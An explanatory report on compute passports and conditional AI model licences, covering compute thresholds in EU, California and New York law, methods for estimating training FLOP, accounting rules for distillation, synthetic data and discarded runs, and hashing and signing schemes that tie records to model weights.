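# Compute passports and conditional model licences: tracking AI training compute from first training run to deployment

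## What compute passports and conditional licences are

A compute passport is a proposed record that stays with an artificial intelligence (AI) model and shows how much computation was used to make it, on what hardware, and which earlier models it descends from, with evidence for each entry. A conditional model licence is an official permission to train, release or modify a model, which the authority can vary, suspend or withdraw if the developer fails to meet the licence's safety conditions. The two are linked because a regulator needs a way to identify the most powerful models and trace their origins before attaching conditions to them.

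In this report, "compute passport" refers to a family of proposals that go by other names, such as model registries, training certificates and compute receipts. No law or technical standard is known to define the term, and its first use cannot be traced. Licensing has a clearer history, and researchers were discussing it for the largest models by 2023.

### Training, weights and FLOP

Most current AI models are neural networks, and their developers end up with a very large set of numbers called weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. An article in Lawfare explains that these numbers start out random, when the system can do nothing useful. Training passes enormous amounts of data through the network and adjusts the weights until the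 system can write software or pass a bar exam. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model or change it.

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a large, varied body of data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific set, and developers often add reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to scores for the model's answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that such enhancements typically need much less computation than pre-training. Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of an existing one.

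A passport has to include a model's lineage, the chain of earlier models and training stages behind it, because fine-tuning and distillation let a company obtain a capable model with little computation of its own. Someone else has already done most of the computation, so a record of the last step alone would leave most of it out. EU guidelines deal with this by counting the compute used for both the original model and the distillation, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

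Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. Ten thousand chips that each run at 10^15 FLOP/s have a combined rate of 10^19 FLOP/s. They would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^26 operations, and under twelve days to perform 10^25, if every chip ran at full speed throughout (in practice they do not). There is no agreed standard for which operations to count, and published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run.

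Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also uses compute. One request uses far less than a training run, but requests from millions of users can add up to more than the training did. A compute passport covers training, which is difficult to separate from inference in practice because the same kinds of chips in the same data centres do both.

### How the two would work together

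Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips and trains a model from scratch with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer opens a record that lists this total, the type and number of chips, and the data centre, and states that the model was not built from an earlier one. The company that rented out the chips adds a signed statement of the chip-hours it supplied, so the regulator need not rely on the developer's word alone. The developer then applies for permission to release the model. Because the total exceeds the legal threshold, the regulator asks for safety test results, finds them adequate, and grants a two-year licence. The licence requires the developer to keep the weights secure and to have outside experts repeat the tests after any major modification.

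A year later the developer distils a smaller version using only 10^23 FLOP, too little to attract attention on its own. But the new model's record links to the first one, so the regulator can see that it descends from a model above the threshold and can withhold permission for the smaller version until it has been tested. At renewal the regulator reviews the same records, along with anything learnt about the models since, and may tighten the conditions or refuse to renew.

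The scenario rests on assumptions that may not hold. The developer might have used a second cluster that isn't in the record, or might attach an accurate record to the wrong weights. Someone who downloads or steals the weights could fine-tune them without keeping a record. Even with a perfect record of training compute, the regulator can only roughly guess what the model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends that lawmakers use a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply) as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. In the scenario, the compute figure determines only who has to take the tests, and the developer's licence depends on the results.

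### Two other meanings of "passport"

A search for "AI passport" mostly turns up things other than compute passports. In medicine, the term refers to a model's documentation. In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe a machine-readable record that gives a medical model a unique, verifiable identity and tracks it from data collection through training to clinical use. They built a tool that gathers the entries automatically and tested it on a model that outlines lesions in prostate scans, with data from more than 14,300 patients. The idea came partly from the EU's Digital Product Passport, a similar record for physical goods. A second medical version, in *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (2025), lets users export the documentation as a PDF and choose which parts of the model's history to include.

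These are the closest existing equivalents of a compute passport, and their automatic collection of entries would work well in one. But they exist to help clinicians, auditors and regulators understand a model whose makers want to be understood. Kalokyri and colleagues keep details of the final selected model only, because storing every training run would create too much overhead. That is sensible for a hospital, but a regulator who suspects that a developer has left out computation may need to see the discarded runs. A document whose level of detail the user chooses would also be of little help to that regulator.

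The other meaning comes from research on intellectual property, where a passport is a secret key that the owner builds into a network so that it performs properly only when the right key is present (*TrustErase*, 2026). *Steganographic Passport* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works. Many networks contain normalisation steps, which take a layer's standardised output x and return γ·x + β, where γ and β are numbers learned in training. In the passport version, the owner instead derives γ and β from secret images, and training pushes the signs of the γ values to match a binary signature the owner has chosen. The owner can later prove ownership by producing the images.

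Earlier schemes of this kind required the owner to retrain the model for every new customer. Cui and colleagues instead hide a picture identifying each customer inside a copy of the owner's passport, so the owner can add customers without retraining and trace misuse to the licence holder responsible. They also note that a more advanced attack can forge the older methods' passports. "Licence" in this literature means a private agreement between owner and customer. The key can help establish who owns the model, but it contains no information about how much compute went into it.

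### Why regulators turned to compute

Compute matters to regulators partly because it loosely tracks capability. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and that developers kept paying for more because the results kept improving. Compute also has practical advantages for regulators. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that data, algorithms and human talent do not share, each with a qualification.

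Compute for large-scale training is detectable because it requires thousands of specialised chips, housed in industrial buildings that draw a lot of power. One cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Sastry and colleagues cite would consume more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellite images will usually reveal such a site, although an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial facility. The images will not show which model is being trained there, or whether the chips are being used for training at all. The owner would have to monitor and report what its customers do to provide that information, which raises privacy concerns.

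Compute is also excludable: whoever has the chips can keep others from using them, most crudely by disconnecting the chips from the network. Data and algorithms can be copied easily by anyone once they are public. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Model weights are just as easy to copy, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Control over compute therefore gives a regulator much more leverage before and during training than after the weights have been released or leaked. A licence that covers later modification needs another source of leverage.

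The third property is that compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Sastry and colleagues distinguish this from the training compute of a particular model, for which the measures were not fully standardised. A passport has to record the model's training compute, and a chip count gives only an upper limit on it, found by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time.

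Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and a single company manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. A register could therefore begin at the factory. This concentration may not last, however, and chip controls give the countries they target a reason to build their own supply chains.

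Together, the four properties make a good case for regulating hardware, but a weaker case that a regulator can follow an individual model. Compute is appealing partly because the alternatives are poor. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising areas for verification and says current techniques for examining a model's inner workings cannot reliably prove anything to another party.

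### From proposals to thresholds in law

The main elements had been proposed by the end of 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that highly capable general models could acquire dangerous abilities unexpectedly and spread quickly once released. They called for a process to set safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility into developers' work, and means of enforcement, which might include licensing the deployment of such models and potentially their development. They suggested initially identifying these models by their very large amount of training compute, but conceded that their definition was not yet precise enough for a statute.

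Other proposals dealt with hardware. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* combined a chip registry with a requirement that owners of many chips register training runs in advance. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that companies renting out large amounts of compute should have to identify their customers, as banks do. The researcher Yonadav Shavit designed a scheme in which chips record snapshots of their work for later inspection. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to track chips, points out that Shavit's scheme needs a directory of chip owners before anyone can be confident that a developer has reported all its training.

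Licensing drew the most opposition. Critics cited by Sastry and colleagues feared it would keep out competitors, concentrate power, and let the largest firms capture their regulator. The campaign group ControlAI still advocates licensing, with a three-tier system of licences above set compute thresholds.

Governments began with reporting requirements. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. Before the order, the government typically learned of a new model when the public did, according to Sastry and colleagues. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, a rate that would reach the model threshold in about twelve days. President Trump revoked the order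 on taking office. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The legislature then passed the narrower Senate Bill 53 in 2025. New York's legislature followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose definition of a frontier model matches California's. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the AI Act's threshold as of 27 July 2026, and Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the duties attached to it.

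| Law | Compute threshold | Main consequences | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, hence "systemic risk"; duties to test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack | In force; threshold unchanged in the July 2026 text | European Commission; Eduverse |
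| California, Senate Bill 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Public report before or at release; incident reports; a published safety framework if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Enacted 29 September 2025 | California Legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar duties, with most incident reports due within 72 hours; large developers must also file a disclosure statement | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Legislature |
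| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notice to the federal government; disclosure of safety test results | Revoked | Sastry and colleagues |

The New York date comes from the codified text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). An amendment also replaced compute with California's revenue test in the state's definition of a large developer, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

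Because the European threshold is a tenth of the American ones, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the EU presumption but outside both state laws. In Europe, a developer may also contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. All three surviving thresholds are likely to become outdated. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover. The Commission must amend the EU threshold when the state of the art requires it. The California Department of Technology is to review the state's definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, but it can only recommend changes.

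None of the four measures is a conditional licence in the full sense, though New York's comes nearest. Once its law takes effect, large developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported facts change materially. This resembles a renewable permission, but the items the statute lists for the statement are the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, not training compute, hardware or lineage. In the EU, by contrast, developers must document how they trained and tested a model and give the authorities that technical documentation on request, but they do not need official approval before release.

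## How the training compute of a model is counted

The legal thresholds for training compute are exact numbers, but developers estimate a model's compute rather than measure it directly. They base the estimate on the design of the model or on the chips that trained it, and they also have to decide which earlier work to include in the total. The choice of method can change the result by a factor of two or so, while the choice of what to include can change it by a factor of forty.

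### Counting from the model

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network, and in a dense transformer every weight takes part in processing every token. Each weight (or parameter) needs about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and costs about twice as much again. That makes six, and the training compute C of a model with P parameters and D training tokens is roughly

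C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The formula omits some work, chiefly the attention steps in which the model compares tokens with one another. These steps take more compute as the text gets longer. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the detailed figure of 4.06 × 10^25. But only about 5 per cent of that model's training used very long texts, and a run mostly on such texts would need the detailed calculation.

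A model's parameter count alone is a poor guide to its training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another example has only 600 million parameters but is trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so only the smaller model passes that threshold.

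### Counting from the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, U the utilisation (the share of that peak the chips achieve) and L the duration in seconds. For example, 30,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 10^7 seconds (about 116 days), perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the same total as the 500-billion-parameter model. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

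Utilisation is the uncertain figure in this calculation. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. At 20 per cent the same cluster performs 6 × 10^25 operations in those 116 days, and at 60 per cent it performs 1.8 × 10^26, so a regulator who knew everything about the cluster except its utilisation could not tell whether the run had passed the American threshold of 10^26. In one of the European Commission's own examples, the developer had published only that the model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, so the Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

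Opinions differ on which method is better. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, describes the model-based method as more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware method, but still require developers to report both. They favour the hardware method because it captures whatever the chips did, regardless of training technique, and because a cloud company could confirm much of the count without learning the model's design. The Commission lets developers choose either method.

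### Where the two estimates part

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A gap of that size could put the same model below the EU's threshold by one method (8 × 10^24) and above it by the other (1.12 × 10^25). They propose taking the geometric mean, here about 9.5 × 10^24, although the study's annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 9.3 × 10^24. Averaging produces a single number for the form but doesn't show which estimate was wrong, so it helps to know where the gaps usually come from.

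Sparse models are one source of error. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so P should count only the active parameters. If the 500-billion-parameter model activated only 50 billion per token, training it on the same data would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and using the total parameter count would overestimate this by a factor of ten. The hardware method needs no correction for this, since idle sub-networks perform no operations. It does need a different peak speed for a finer kind of sparsity, in which Nvidia chips skip half the weights in each small block.

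Number formats mainly complicate estimates based on hardware. Chips can handle numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the operations they can perform per second. Using the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run therefore gives about half the true total. Many runs mix formats, so they have no single value of H to look up.

The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all count every operation equally, whatever its number format. Erben and colleagues justify this by noting that a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations. They find the rule harder to keep for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with far simpler steps. For such models they suggest lowering the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, which would reduce the example's total from 1.2 × 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^24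 operations. But the 0.16 comes from comparing energy use rather than counting operations, which is hard to reconcile with their principle that all operations are equal.

Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the factor of 6 in the formula to 8, so the chips would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations for a model for which the formula gives 1.2 × 10^26. Whether the hardware estimate includes this extra work depends on how the developer measures utilisation. A figure derived from tokens processed per second excludes it, while a log of how busy the chips were includes it.

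The model-based formula works least well for reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and then the weights change. A count based on the tokens the model learns from leaves out the compute used to produce and score the answers. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

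The hardware method counts all of this, provided the developer includes every chip that took part. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of language models, is an example of a careful account. It applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of training separately, with a separate entry for the 32 chips that only scored answers during each reinforcement learning stage. Even so, the figures for the larger model are partly based on utilisation rates measured on the smaller one.

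Hardware totals cannot separate two jobs that share a chip, which matters if the law counts one job and exempts the other. They also leave out work done on someone else's chips, such as when the developer pays to query a rival's model.

### One family of models, two totals

Beyond how to count a given piece of work, there is a larger disagreement about which work belongs to which model, which a hypothetical family of models illustrates. A developer trains a 500-billion-parameter base model, then uses it as a teacher to write practice problems for later training. Generating each token takes 2 operations per parameter, or 10^12 FLOP, so 2 × 10^25 FLOP produces about 20 trillion tokens, most of which the developer discards. The developer then completes the model with reinforcement learning. Afterwards, a customer fine-tunes a copy of the finished model, and the developer separately distils a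 small student from it.

| Stage | Compute for this stage (FLOP) | Total with everything before it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Teacher-generated data | 2 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Reinforcement learning (finished model) | 3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Customer's fine-tuned version | 5 × 10^24 | 1.75 × 10^26 |
| Student distilled from the finished model | 4 × 10^24 | 1.74 × 10^26 |

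The student's total excludes the customer's work, which is on a different branch. If only the student's own training counts, its total is 4 × 10^24, below the European and American thresholds. If its teacher's training history also counts, the total is 1.74 × 10^26, above all of them. The same model is therefore above or below the thresholds depending only on the accounting rule.

The larger figure includes the teacher's compute, on which the student's abilities depend. But it assigns the same 1.7 × 10^26 of inherited compute to a student small enough to run on a phone as to one nearly as good as its teacher. If the developer distils ten students, their larger figures add up to more than 1.7 × 10^27, even though the teacher's compute was used only once. Anyone comparing declared training with a data centre's total capacity therefore needs the smaller figure.

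### What the published rules include

The European Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is shorter and excludes more compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* partly in response to that brief. They propose seven principles and worry mainly that developers will arrange their work to keep the reported number low.

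Anthony Aguirre's definition, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, is the most abstract and is part of a plan for a hard cap on compute. For any output of a model, he counts all the digital computations that could have changed that output if their results had been different. He traces these back through the model's training and data, stopping where a human has made a significant change to the input.

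| Item | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Count | Not addressed | Count, unless the data are public | Count |
| Training the teacher | Count, unless it is an open model from someone else | Not addressed | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded runs | Count | Leave out | Leave out if only humans learned from them | Leave out if a human discarded them |
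| Recomputation | Count | Leave out | Leave out | Not addressed |
| Open resources | Leave out, except the developer's own recent releases | Not addressed | Leave out public synthetic data; count reused weights | No exemption |
| Permitted error | Reasonable, documented estimates | Shortcuts that change the total by less than 5% | 30% of the reported figure | Approximations allowed, no figure given |
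| The student | At least 1.74 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 plus the cost of the teacher's outputs | At least 1.74 × 10^26 |

A proposal on an online forum goes further than any of these. It would add up all the computation in a model's causal history back to September 2021, including that of earlier models that wrote any of the training data. It is also the only one to weight operations by number format, counting an 8-bit multiplication as 1 standard FLOP, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 32-bit one as 1.3. A developer could avoid tracing its inputs only by starting from random numbers and data that provably existed before the cut-off date. Any recent collection of web pages contains text written by models, and nobody could say how much compute went into producing that text.

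All these rules cover the compute used to train the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing legal threshold imposes a duty based on the compute used to run it afterwards.

### Teachers and synthetic data

The Commission counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate training examples, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. Contrary to the summary by Technology's Legal Edge, the annex lists the teacher's own training among the things a developer may leave out.

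A student model may reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if the teacher's training is left out, because generating the student's training data also counts. The finished teacher uses 10^12 FLOP per token, so generating 6 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the student brings the total to 10^25. A developer could stay below the threshold by using a smaller teacher or having it generate fewer tokens. Publishing the examples would also work, because the Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can obtain, on the grounds that such data may be indistinguishable from everything else on the web.

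The result is odder if the developer instead makes the small model by cutting weights out of the finished model and retraining what is left. The guidelines count the training behind any weights that go into a new model, so this version would count as 1.74 × 10^26 even if it performed no better than the distilled one. Much the same holds for merging, which combines the weights of several models. Erben and colleagues would count the training of a shared ancestor only once. Merging two copies of the finished model, each fine-tuned with 5 × 10^24, would then give a total of 1.8 × 10^26, whereas adding the full totals of both copies would give 3.5 × 10^26.

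Erben and colleagues would also have left out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They argue that the data can serve many models, that nobody can measure how much of a teacher model's training ends up in the examples it generates, and that a company generating its own data should not have a higher count than one that buys the same data. But they acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute, and the Commission followed the recital.

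Casper and colleagues cite a real case against the exemption for teacher models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. According to Casper and colleagues, V3 relied heavily on distillation from a stronger model, R1, whose cost DeepSeek had not published and did not include. If the law also left out the teacher, developers would have a reason to move as much work as possible into it.

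### Discarded runs

Before releasing a model, developers usually try different settings and abandon some runs, and they often pick the best of several finished candidates. Aguirre doesn't count failed runs that a human rejected. Under his definition, the numbers computed in those runs never reach the final model, and the human decision breaks the causal chain. By the same logic, if a program picked the winner automatically, the losing runs would count, because a different score could have changed the final model. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission reach a similar result more simply, reasoning that a failed run contributes at most what people learned from it.

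Casper and colleagues argue that failed runs are part of how the developer arrived at a capable model, and that exempting them invites gaming. Suppose the developer trains four versions of the student and releases the best. Under their rule, the four runs total 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold even without the teacher's compute. Under the other rules, only the released version's 4 × 10^24 counts, although choosing among four versions made the released model better. A developer could exploit the exemption by calling almost any run an experiment.

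The gaming argument is convincing for rival candidates like these but much weaker for general research. A failed experiment may inform many later models or none, and Casper and colleagues admit that it will sometimes be unclear which research belongs to which model. They propose an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each exemption and estimate. This would suit a compute passport well. A single total is useful only under the counting rule that produced it, but regulators could apply their own rules to separate entries for the teacher, the synthetic data and the discarded runs.

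### Open resources, safety work and error

Casper and colleagues would let a developer who builds on someone else's open model leave out the compute behind that model. Often nobody can reconstruct the figure, and everyone already has access to the model's abilities. So if another company had released the 1.7 × 10^26 model openly, the student's count would fall to 4 × 10^24 even under these stricter rules. To stop developers from releasing a half-finished model and then leaving out its compute, a regulator could still count any model the same developer had released within, say, six months before the new project began, though a developer could avoid this by waiting longer. Casper and colleagues also suggest that regulators might treat further work on an open model that already exceeds a threshold as a special case, but they don't say how.

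Casper and colleagues also exempt work done purely to reduce risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the count doesn't discourage it. The Commission exempts only diagnostic work such as testing, which doesn't change the weights. Erben and colleagues advise against a general safety exemption, because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and safety work is hard to tell apart from capability work. That objection seems right for fine-tuning, where developers have an incentive to label capability work as safety work, but it is weaker for tests.

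The permitted errors in the table cover different things. The Frontier Model Forum's 5 per cent covers deliberate shortcuts, such as ignoring minor operations. The Commission's 30 per cent covers everything the developer might have got wrong, so a model reported at 7.7 × 10^24 may actually just exceed 10^25. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. In the invented family, the whole reinforcement learning stage makes up 18 per cent, so it could be left without its own entry unless the regulator asked for one. The regulator also usually has to rely on the developer's own figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on reported compute in any of the three jurisdictions it examined.

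### When a customer modifies the model

The customer who fine-tuned a copy of the finished model may be responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original's training. The Commission set the threshold as a proportion because the same change, made with the same data, takes more compute on a larger model. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the new one is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to such models.

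A third of 1.7 × 10^26 is about 5.7 × 10^25. The customer used 5 × 10^24, or 3 per cent of the original compute, and so remains a customer. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues for a lower threshold, citing evidence that fine-tuning with 15 per cent of the original compute can produce new general capabilities. It recommends that American regulators count fine-tuning above that level, whether in one round or several. The customer would also be below this threshold, which is about 2.6 × 10^25 for this model.

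But the customer can apply the one-third rule only if it knows how much compute went into the original. If the developer hasn't disclosed the figure and the customer cannot estimate it, the limit under the guidelines is instead a third of the legal threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is 3.3 × 10^24. The customer's 5 × 10^24 is above that, so the same fine-tuning of the same model makes it a provider with the full set of duties. A compute passport that travelled with the model would give the customer the original total and raise its limit seventeenfold.

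## What the record contains and how it is tied to the weights

The original compute total is useful to a customer who fine-tuned the model only if it belongs to the file they downloaded, not to another model with a similar name. Deciding what the record should contain is mostly a matter of policy, but tying it to the weights is a technical problem, and software security has already solved parts of it.

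### The entries

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed list of possible entries and proposes that national governments keep a central database of the most capable models. Developers would have to register any model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP or 10^14 tokens, or that uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time. The compute threshold would drop to 10^23 FLOP if the model's training data or demonstrated abilities relate to high-risk areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

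The table sets their main fields beside what a compute passport would need in addition.

| Field | Proposed for the register | Also needed in a compute passport |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Legal name, contact details, a unique name for each version, whether it is on the market | A fingerprint of the weights |
| Size | Total parameters, within 10%; average active parameters | Nothing more |
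| Training compute | One total for pre-training and all later training, within 10% of an independent assessment | A separate figure for each stage, with the counting method |
| Training data | Number of tokens, within 5%; broad types such as text, images or genetic data | Which data came from other models |
| Hardware | Combined speed of the clusters in FLOP/s; name of any cloud provider; less firmly, number and type of chips | How long the chips ran, and at what utilisation |
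| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | Nothing more |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of whatever tests the developer ran | A fingerprint of the version tested |
| Lineage | No field | Parent and teacher models, with links to their records |

McKernon and colleagues would also collect a general description of the architecture, the model's purpose, how openly the developer has released it, and how it is monitored after release. They leave out the location of data centres because it could help a saboteur. They list the provenance of training data in their summary but drop it from their detailed recommendation, because developers fear copyright claims and would resist. A general register can omit provenance, but a compute passport needs it because some of the counting rules depend on which model wrote the training data.

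The missing lineage field is a bigger problem. The student distilled with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would normally fall below the register's threshold and need no entry, even though its teacher was trained with 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Compute increases between versions of a model can also go unreported. To limit paperwork, McKernon and colleagues let developers group models into families and ask for a full new entry mainly when a version exceeds the most capable earlier one by 20 per cent, for example in size, compute or data. For other versions, the developer reports only the name. Read literally, this rule would let a developer raise training compute by 19 per cent three times in a row, or 69 per cent in total, without filing a new compute figure.

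### Who can read it and who keeps it current

Under the 2024 proposal, approved officials could read the entries, while the public could only search for a model and learn whether its developer had registered it. McKernon and colleagues worry that compute and architecture details would help competitors, and that test results would show criminals which abilities to look for. But a customer who wants to apply the European one-third rule needs the model's compute total and, as a member of the public, would not get it. A passport would have to release that total at least to companies that modify the model.

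Developers would check their own entries twice a year and confirm or correct them. If a correction overwrites the old figure, nobody can later see what the developer first reported. The medical passport in *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* has an audit log that records each creation, change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible. That passport has no field for training compute, but a compute passport could use the same kind of log.

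McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public release rather than before training. They argue that early figures are unreliable and that many models never reach the public, though they accept that a stolen model could do harm before release. They also advise against building licensing into the register, because safety standards are still immature and developers would resist. A government could add licences separately later, but to license training it would need the first entries much earlier than this proposal provides them.

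### From a weight file to a chain of records

The developer first computes a hash of the weights. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, the fingerprint in the table. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

For very large models, Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes hashing each layer separately and then combining the hashes in pairs until a single hash covers every layer. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Sharif treats the training data the same way, which lets a developer prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the rest, but not that a document was absent. For a collection of 15 million documents, the number in Sharif's example, a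 proof that a document was included needs only about 24 hashes.

Sharif's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The surname straight after "draft" in its file name marks it, by convention, as an individual submission rather than the work of an IETF group. Sharif, who works for a company called CyberSecAI, is the only author. The draft's expiry date was 2 October 2026. It is a useful worked design but has no standing as a standard.

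The developer next writes a statement about the training run, includes the hash of the resulting weights, and signs the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) say the statement should cover the datasets, the training code, the software environment, the main settings, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a checksum of the logs. They use in-toto, an open format for statements about how software was made, and sign the statement through Sigstore, an open-source signing system. If someone attaches the statement to a different model, the hash visibly won't match that model's weights.

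Tan and colleagues' statement does not contain enough information for a compute passport. The hardware method of counting needs four figures, and the statement gives only the duration and, through the chip type, the peak speed. It omits the number of chips and their utilisation, though these fields would be easy to add. The chip type is recorded only as a hash, so a regulator would need the original value to check against the hash.

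Hashing can keep an entry confidential, since the developer can publish the hash now and show the regulator the contents later. But short entries can be guessed. A compute total rounded to two digits has only a few hundred plausible values, and anyone could hash them all and find the match. To prevent this, the developer would have to add a long random string to the entry before hashing it.

The third step is to link the statement to the records that came before it. In Sharif's design, each record contains the hash of the previous one, in a chain that runs from the training data to the weights, any compressed version, the deployment and then each answer. If someone alters an old record, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The record for a compressed version contains the hashes of the original and compressed weights, and the size of the errors that compression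 introduced in each layer. An unusually large error in one layer may indicate tampering.

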